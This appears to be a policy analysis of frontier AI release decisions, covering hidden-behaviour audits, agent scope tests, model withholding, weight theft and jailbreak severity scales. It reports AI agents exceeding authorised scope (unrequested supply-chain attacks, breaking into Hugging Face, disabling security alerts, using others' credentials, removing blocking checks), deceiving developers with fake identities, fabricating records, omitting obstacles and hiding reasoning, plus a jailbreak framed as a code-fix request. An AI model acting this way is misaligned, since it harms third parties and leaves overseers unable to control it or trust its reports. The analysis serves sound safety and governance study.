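The results varied widely with the behaviour. Using conversation alone, the agent identified an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. The results also depended on the training method. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less when models had learned from example conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared after the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Ordinary post-training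 is more like training on example conversations, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to what an audit would find.

All 56 models had hidden behaviour, so these success rates don't measure how often the agent would report hidden behaviour in a model that has none. If the agent makes ten guesses about such a model, all ten will be wrong, and a developer could waste a lot of work investigating them. But the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better with the same tools.

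Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, might find what conversation misses. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent five interpretability tools. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. Sometimes the agent had useful evidence and still failed, because it didn't use the tool enough, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't understand it.

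One of the five tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often recognise, such as a topic or a tone. It gave little benefit on any type of model. The tool picked out the 50 strongest features in one of the network's 80 layers at each token of 50 general prompts. If a model favours a country only when discussing that country's foreign policy, and none of the prompts mention foreign policy, the relevant features may never appear.

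Interpretability can support or undermine a specific suspicion about hidden behaviour, and sometimes suggest a new one. To rule out hidden behaviour, researchers would have to explain what the whole network does on every kind of input. They have come close to this only for tiny networks with one layer.

### Whether a model stays within its authorised scope

A model can exceed its instructions even if nobody deliberately trained it to. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that nobody can test for this exhaustively, because that would require testing the model in every situation it might meet.

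Testing is easier here than for jailbreaks in one respect, because nobody is searching for the input that makes the agent fail. A failure rate on realistic tasks can therefore predict the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if there had been no flags, the rule of three would only support an upper bound of one in 18,000 on the failure rate.

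The bound holds only if the simulated tasks resemble the real ones, and two tests of the same models in 2026 show how much the choice of tasks matters. OpenAI designed one test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Fast Company Middle East reports the results. In the other, UK AISI tested Astra before its release for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives AISI's figures.

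| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: model goes beyond its authorised target | 48.2% | 0% |
| UK AISI: model completes an unrequested supply-chain attack in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra is the safer model in one row and the more dangerous one in the other. OpenAI may have trained Astra against failures like the one in July, which could improve its score on a test modelled on that incident without making it more careful elsewhere. The tests also measure different things. AISI's figure counts only completed attacks, so a weaker model could appear safer because its attacks failed. That is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because AISI also reported that Astra engaged in various unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

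Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The ambiguous reply might excuse some of the attacks, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI changed the instructions to explicitly confine the task to a list of local systems.

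AISI ran the test with Astra's cyber classifiers switched off, so the 29.2% measures the model's tendencies rather than the risk from the product customers use. If the classifiers stopped 99% of these attacks, the rate would fall to about one run in 340. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed the simulation. Models may notice other tests too, and their written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

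### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it wanted the model to be better at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. These faults are worse together, because a user who receives an inaccurate report may not discover that the agent did something unauthorised.

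OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the card's main findings. The new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving agents' work, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

GPT-6.2's similar performance to GPT-6 Astra is weaker evidence of a repair than the release might suggest. GPT-6 Astra completed unrequested attacks in 29.2% of AISI's runs, so the similarity offers little reassurance that GPT-6.2 stays within the scope of its tasks. Leaving out obstacles is also close to the reporting fault that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't show that. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests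 to become more misleading as models improve.

According to the system card, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for unauthorised behaviour and strengthened containment during internal training and testing. It also planned to offer the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. These measures can reduce the harm from a model that exceeds its scope, but they don't show that it does so less often.

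OpenAI describes three ways of checking how its models behave. The first is a fixed set of tests. For GPT-6.2, these covered whether agents bypass explicit denials, attack systems outside their task, exceed their permissions, carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, or mislead users about obstacles. In a recent study, OpenAI found that models that scored better on one such test also tended to behave better in real use. This supports using the tests to compare models, but OpenAI's and AISI's results disagreed, which is a good reason not to rely on any single test.

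OpenAI also monitors its agents during training and internal use. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them. Nobody is likely to write a test for that misunderstanding. But monitors can miss failures, and rare failures may take a long time to appear.

To find rare failures, OpenAI uses AI auditors that keep changing a task to see when the model misbehaves. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and trying to get out of a restricted environment to recover lost data. Some models fabricated records to replace missing ones without telling the user. When the auditors find a confirmed problem that the existing fixed tests missed, OpenAI adds a new test for it. OpenAI says it wants these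 audits to become a core part of its safety cases. For now, the audits are better at showing that a failure can happen than at estimating how often it will, because the auditors choose conditions that make failure more likely.

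## Whether holding a model back lowers the risk

Holding back a model that its developer can't show to be secure doesn't always make the world safer, although people who want all such models held back assume it does. Attackers may have another model that is nearly as good, thieves may copy the withheld model from the developer's servers, and the developer's staff will probably keep using it.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

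Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. To estimate it, an analyst names a specific threat and the people behind it, then works out how much harm those people can already do and which defences stop them. The analyst next looks for evidence that the model adds to the harm, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the estimate.

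Six of seven published studies on the misuse of open-weight models left out or only partly completed some of these steps. Kapoor and colleagues also tried the method and found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders had used such tools for years. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because open models made these much easier for non-experts to produce.

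The conclusion about cybersecurity dates from February 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports an October 2026 result on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per exploit.

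The answer also depends on what attackers can already do with other models. In the invented safety-case example earlier, the safeguarded model raises attackers' chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, which adds 200 expected deaths a year. If another available model already gives them a 0.25% chance, the new one adds only 50.

Comparing each model with its predecessors can hide a gradual increase in risk, though. Ten releases that each add 20 deaths a year may all look tolerable, but together they add 200. Kapoor and colleagues accept more than one baseline, and an estimate should give both the increase from each release and the total increase. They also warn that their method can't settle a release decision by itself, because it doesn't weigh a model's benefits, the downsides of not releasing it, or risks nobody has thought of.

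### How good the substitutes are

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. Some open-weight models hardly need jailbreaking. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

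Holding back a model therefore helps only to the extent that the model is better than these substitutes. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests of general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, tests hacking skills and simulates attacks on networks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models.

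| Estimate | Ability measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The open models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost AISI an estimated $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

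Measuring the lag in months can understate how far open models trail closed ones on the hardest tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint US and UK test in July of Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most severe kind of exploit on any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The case for holding a model back is strongest just after such a jump, when attackers have no good substitute.

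### What a few months buy

If an equally capable open-weight model will appear in four months, withholding the model in the example avoids about 67 expected deaths, rather than the 200 it would avoid over a full year. Once the open model is out, attackers have the example's 2% chance of success with an unprotected model, and expected deaths rise to 2,000 a year whether or not the first developer released its model.

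The arrival date of the open model matters much more than the first developer's own release. If withholding delayed that arrival by a month, it would prevent another 158 deaths (a twelfth of the 1,900 that an unprotected model adds each year). Withholding could cause such a delay because competitors can train their models on a released model's answers, which is called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggest GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, didn't respond to Axios. If distillation speeds up competitors a lot, it may be the best reason to withhold a model, but one company's restraint would achieve little while its rivals keep selling models of similar quality.

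The delay also gives defenders time to prepare. If security teams with access to the strongest model can fix 20% of the remaining flaws in a widely used program each month, they would remove 59% of the flaws in four months and 79% in seven. An organisation that installs updates three months late would have only 20% of the flaws fixed if the open model arrives after four months, and 59% if it arrives after seven. Organisations that update quickly therefore benefit most, and those running software that nobody is checking gain almost nothing.

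Defenders can use this time only if they have the model, so a developer that withholds it from everyone wastes much of the delay's value. This is a strong argument for vetted access over complete withholding. The benefit of delay is also less certain for biological threats, where preparing can take years and AISI's cyber estimate doesn't apply.

The effect of holding models back also depends on which models are covered. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk doesn't appear to cover open-source models so far. A release rule with the same gap would hold back models that have monitoring while leaving open-source models, which don't, on the market.

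### Safeguards that survive retraining

A developer that hosts a model can watch how people use it, fix its filters, ban accounts and switch it off. Publishing the weights gives up all of this permanently, because anyone can run a copy on a private machine. The published weights retain the model's refusal training, but it offers little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Retraining can remove refusals altogether, usually in a few hundred steps or fewer, each of which adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples.

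The most promising alternative is to stop the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered text. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the main training set by dropping every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats but no worse on tests of unrelated abilities.

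O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, more than ten times the retraining that safeguards added after the main training had withstood.

That much retraining is still cheap. It took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, although a larger model would cost more. Good training material may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues used a research dataset that, together with its tests, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. But only one group has to succeed, because it can then publish the retrained weights for everyone else to use.

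A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it, and the filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. An additional defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the passage could read it without the model, so the model may not add much. It could add more if the attacker needs help combining many passages.

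The experiment tested only biology, using small models and multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which a developer can't filter out without ruining a coding model. Filtering may therefore help least with cyberattacks, where open models are already causing the most concern.

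Developers of open models can also delay releasing the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 because of the model's cyber abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay lets a company learn from how people use the hosted model while it can still change or withdraw it.

### Theft of a withheld model

A model is withheld only for as long as nobody steals its weights. The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and governments, about how to protect weights. Stealing them is attractive because the thief avoids the expense of training a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, whereas running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

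RAND defines five security levels by how capable an attacker each should stop. Level 1 is enough against hobbyists. Level 5 should withstand the world's most elite attackers, with measures comparable to those that protect nuclear weapons (AI Frontiers, *The Hidden AI Frontier*, 2025). In its Gemini 2.5 documentation, Google claims alignment with level 2. AI Frontiers considered it impossible to say exactly which level each company had reached.

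Companies have also promised to improve. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies whose published policies include measures to protect information. A published policy helps hold a company to its promises, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the protection works.

Withholding a model can make it easier to protect. A commercial model must always be available online, which RAND identifies as a major obstacle to isolating it. A company could keep an unreleased model on machines with no outside connection, but its researchers would find that slow and inconvenient. AI Frontiers also argues that level 5 would be too expensive for any single company.

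If the company withholds the model but keeps it on ordinary networks, a foreign intelligence service could steal it months before outside defenders have used it to find vulnerabilities. Withholding the model would then protect the public from ordinary criminals but leave the most capable attackers with a secret advantage.

### Models in use inside the company

Developers also deploy models they haven't released, using them to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. AI Frontiers warns that a faulty model with access to company systems could misuse them or pass subtle flaws on to its successors. Withholding such a model from the public reduces misuse by outsiders, but doesn't prevent the model itself from taking unauthorised actions.

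An incident in July 2026 showed that people outside the company can also be harmed. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents built on unreleased models when the agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated separately and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Withholding the models from customers would not have protected Hugging Face.

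Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November) that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed sources told her that these models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some of them hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to keep future models internal or stop training new ones.

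The number of sources makes it hard to dismiss the account as one person's grievance, but it doesn't show how common the view is. Worried employees are more likely to speak to a reporter, and readers can't check the tests they describe. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model for more security work.

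Anthropic's reply is right about theft and unauthorised actions, though strangers are less able to misuse a model they can't reach. A company could use the same argument to play down the value of withholding a model it wants to sell, while Yudkowsky and Soares could use it to support their view that building the model is the dangerous step.

Defenders of internal-only use can reasonably reply that a company has much more control over its own staff than over millions of customers. It can log every action, cut off the model's internet access, and give the model access only to copies of its systems. These limits make withholding much safer, but they also reduce the speed that makes internal use attractive. The companies most eager to use a new model for research therefore have the strongest reason to loosen the limits.

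### What withholding costs

Defenders lose a useful tool when a developer withholds a model from them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Each seems to be right about a different kind of defender. A technology company with skilled engineers can start using a new model during an attack, but most hospitals would have to wait for a supplier to do it for them.

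Outside researchers lose access too. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies often retire closed models, which prevents others from repeating experiments, and that some research on safety and on models' inner workings requires the weights. The auditing study with 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, for example, needed a model that its researchers could retrain. Older open models may be good enough for much of this work, but results from small or old models often don't carry over to frontier models. Companies could also give selected researchers deeper access to their newest models, which would help, but the companies would then choose who studies their products.

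The concentration of power is harder to fix. If only one company has a model that can speed up research, it can use that model to build the next one, and then it has even less reason to share. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. If internal models keep getting further ahead of released ones, a few firms will decide who benefits from such abilities, and outsiders will struggle to judge how dangerous the models are.

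Supporters of withholding have a strong reply, because a company can end a delay at any time but can never recall published weights. They can also argue that public oversight is a better check on a powerful company than giving everyone a copy of its most dangerous model. The order against Fable 5 shows how forcefully a government can act on a model it knows about, but it may not know about one that never leaves the company. AI Frontiers therefore proposes that the US government require more disclosure about companies' most capable internal models and extend CAISI's voluntary tests to earlier stages of development.

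## What standard a release should have to meet

A government that can order a model off the market needs a rule for when to do so. In June 2026 the US government acted against Claude Fable 5 before anyone had agreed on a rule, and AI companies have been drafting one since.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered this class of model too disruptive for general release with any existing safeguards. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch. The US government, UK AISI and private testers also helped it attack the safeguards, for thousands of hours in total, so the government already knew something about the model before it went on sale.

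Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. They reportedly did this by presenting a security exercise as a request to fix code, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

After learning of Amazon's report, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern on Friday 12 June. Export controls restrict which people abroad, and which foreigners at home, may receive a country's sensitive technology. The directive took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

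Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because its users had been vetted. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Most of what is public about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, the company it acted against. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the national security concern, and that officials had at first offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* gives the likely reasoning, which is that jailbreaking a frontier model into supplying offensive cyber abilities could give those abilities to people who would use them against the country.

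That concern deserves more weight than Anthropic gave it. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and it is built on the same model as Mythos 5. One successful bypass is some evidence that others exist. An official who heard about the bypass on a Friday afternoon couldn't know whether it would also expose something much worse, and a short halt to find out would have been defensible even if it turned out not to.

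A halt is harder to defend when it has no stated reason and no stated condition for ending it. Anthropic says it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic also complained that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". This is right if the standard was that no narrow jailbreak may exist, since Anthropic concedes that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks. But the government can't have held to that standard, because it let Fable 5 return after Anthropic had blocked one technique and while Anthropic was openly predicting more jailbreaks. The government's condition seems to have been closer to requiring Anthropic to fix the known bypass.

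A company could live with that condition, though it might lose many days of service. The controls lasted 18 days. If testers found four such bypasses a year and each led to a suspension of the same length, the model would be unavailable for 72 days. Competitors would also become more cautious. Techzine reports that OpenAI chose a staggered release of its GPT-5.6 models over a full public one, and infers that it did so because of what had happened to Fable 5.

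### How minor the jailbreak was

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor mainly because weaker models could do the same thing. It reports that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it named, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, switching off Fable 5 took nothing away from attackers. Techzine describes Kimi K2.7 as open source, so no government could have taken it off the market anyway.

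These are Anthropic's own tests. One reason for caution about them is that a known flaw can be much easier to find a second time, depending on how much the testers tell each model about where to look.

The tests also compare only what Amazon's researchers happened to obtain, which is little evidence of what else the technique could have obtained. Anthropic would reply that there was nothing valuable to obtain, since it says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models. Testers could check this by trying the technique on code containing flaws that only Mythos 5 can find and counting how many Fable 5 reports.

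The third difficulty is Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic describes the behaviour in Amazon's report as routine defensive work that its classifiers block only out of caution, but its published list of cyber uses puts developing exploits under high-risk dual use. Part of what the model did therefore belonged to a more serious category than Anthropic's summary suggests, although an exploit for a simple flaw that was already public probably matters very little.

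Outside opinion has mostly favoured Anthropic, without adding much evidence. Techzine agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most and calls the US response outsized, but admits it knows very little about the specifics. The best-placed outsiders are the researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Anthropic says they tested the old and new safeguards and, by its summary, agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI also independently verified the new classifier's success rate of over 99% against Amazon's technique, but Anthropic doesn't claim this in its announcement.

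With a 99% block rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic responds that the few replies that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The protection therefore depends on both the block rate and Anthropic's judgement of what counts as too little detail to help.

The new classifier flags more harmless coding requests than the old one, though Anthropic hasn't said how many more. The Resilient Cyber article gives a small example of what Fable 5's users put up with. Its author was using the model to look for recent research on jailbreaks when the classifier passed him to Opus 4.8.

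He also mentions that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, had claimed to have broken Fable 5 by other means. Anthropic maintained at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both could be right if Pliny's jailbreak was narrow, but the industry had no agreed way to grade such claims.

### Scales for grading a jailbreak

Software companies have had a common scale for years. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a number from 0 to 10, so that a vendor, a customer and a regulator can discuss how bad it is. Anthropic borrowed the idea. It has been drafting a similar scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders access to Mythos models. Anthropic published an early version soon after Fable 5 returned, with four axes:

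| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already take the attacker as far | The output is at expert level, or speeds experts up significantly, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
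| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is about skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation is about skill at using language models. So a jailbreak could be easy to use and still produce nothing a competent hacker would want.

The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a critical jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a low one.

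Adding scores makes sense on a logarithmic scale because it is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. A jailbreak that does ten times the damage and reaches ten times as many attackers is 100 times as bad. But adding scores can give a positive total even when one of the quantities is zero and the product should be zero too. A jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new would still get points for being well known and effortless. Anthropic's draft therefore stops the scoring and rates the finding CJS-0 if capability gain is zero.

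Graders can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. For instance, they can raise it if the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if there is no quick fix, or if the jailbreak is more serious when combined with others that are still open.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in logging software that huge numbers of other programs rely on. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. The same behaviour from a jailbroken model today gives a capability gain of zero, because every scanner detects the flaw, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

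This is a sensible way to decide which reports to deal with first. It is less suitable for deciding whether to release a model, because the severity grade for one company's jailbreak depends on what every other company has released. If a competitor releases an unguarded model with a dangerous ability, the grades for everyone else's jailbreaks fall, even though the world has become more dangerous.

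The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own framework in November 2026. *Explained* (Kumari) lists four factors that closely follow Anthropic's: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the framework scores each factor from 0 to 3, and that capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the result.

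An invented example shows why a ceiling and a floor help. Jailbreak A helps a beginner run simple scans, so its capability gain is only 1, but it is broad, easy to use and widely known, and scores 3 on each of those factors. Jailbreak B gives experts a new way into banks' networks, so its capability gain is 3, but it is narrow (1), hard to use (1) and secret (0). Adding the scores gives A 10 points and B 5, so a company that followed the totals would fix A first. A ceiling and a floor tied to capability gain should lower A's score and raise B's.

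The Forum is treating version 1.0 as a trial and is taking comments until 21 December. The Resilient Cyber article already makes some of the criticisms it can expect, drawing on two decades of experience with CVSS. CVSS severity scores turned out to be a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. The article cites research in which fixing the highest-scoring flaws reduced risk no more than fixing flaws at random, and says that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped tying federal repair deadlines to CVSS scores. Scores of this kind leave out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and what the affected system can reach, so a jailbreak of a shop's customer service bot would get the same grade on either new scale as the same jailbreak of an agent with access to a company's live systems. Kumari reports that Microsoft also recommends judging an incident by its consequences instead of the technique.

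Both scales also belong to companies whose products they would grade. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to run them, and considers the security organisation OWASP the most natural choice because it already has a broader scoring project for AI. The author helped found that project, so he isn't neutral, but the concern about company ownership is reasonable. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes what happens without an outside referee. He runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, and he knows people at most of them. Even so, he says, the developers dispute the severity of findings, set their own timelines for fixes, and don't guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak.

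A shared scale would narrow these disputes, but somebody still has to award the points.

### Scoring Amazon's finding

The Fable 5 case is a good test of Anthropic's draft, because the two sides disagreed about exactly the thing it is supposed to measure. On the public evidence, the scoring would go like this:

1. *Capability gain.* Anthropic says every model it tested could reproduce the exploit and that many could find the same flaws. If the grader accepts this, the score is zero. The scoring stops, and the finding that took Fable 5 off the market is CJS-0.
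2. *Breadth.* A grader who gives at least 1 for capability gain carries on. Amazon's researchers found more than one vulnerability, so the technique escapes the automatic zero for working on only one. Anthropic's first description mentions a single codebase, which suggests a fairly low score unless the technique also works elsewhere.
3. *Ease of weaponisation.* Asking a model to fix code takes no special skill with language models, so this score is high.
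4. *Discoverability.* Programmers ask models to fix code all day, and somebody would have stumbled on the technique sooner or later. By the end of June the press had described it. This score is high too, perhaps the maximum.

The other three scores count if the first is 1 but not if it is zero, and two of those three are high.

Anthropic and the government could read the same report and disagree about that score because they were asking different questions. Anthropic's draft measures how far a single successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, which favours judging the answers Amazon actually got. An official responsible for national security would worry more about the answers the next person might get. The draft lets graders raise the level for a severe output, but has no provision for outputs that somebody merely suspects are possible. A better version could require graders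 to run the technique on a fixed set of harder problems before scoring it zero.

The speed of independent testing also matters. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had checked that GPT-5.5 and other public models could match what it had seen, but the government had to either believe the company or wait for its own testers. If CAISI kept a set of widely available models ready for such comparisons, it might be able to produce a first independent score within a day. That would have made the government's choice that Friday less stark.

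Even a perfect scale would grade only the jailbreaks that people have found, so a model nobody has attacked would have none to grade. A release standard based on the scale would need a further rule, such as "no open jailbreak above CJS-2 after outside experts have spent 1,000 hours looking". The required search would matter at least as much as the CJS-2 limit.

### What the law requires

The law doesn't supply such a rule either, at least in the United States.

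| Instrument | What it asks of a developer | Whether it can block a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Go ahead only after judging the model's systemic risks acceptable | Yes, but mainly by the developer's own criteria |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Cooperation with the government on frontier AI security | The government used export controls instead |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | No |
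| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |

The EU's Code comes closest to a release standard. A company that signs it commits to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale, are acceptable. The company writes its own criteria for "acceptable" and has to explain them to the EU's AI Office. Two developers could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same evidence and both comply. As a backstop, the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. To use this power against a jailbreakable model, the Commission would still have to decide how much jailbreaking to tolerate.

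President Trump signed the executive order, on promoting advanced AI innovation and security, ten days before the directive against Fable 5. Anthropic says the order sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. The company has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It hopes to build a voluntary common standard with the government and its competitors, but it also says such rules should eventually become law through strong regulation.

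The government therefore used a law designed for a different purpose. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, whereas a release standard concerns whether a product is safe enough for anyone to use. This is why, under the directive, an American with bad intentions could have kept using Fable 5, while foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped repair it could not.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops that ban and relies on disclosure. Courts could have enforced the ban, but they would have had to decide what "unreasonable" means for a model that everyone agrees can be jailbroken.

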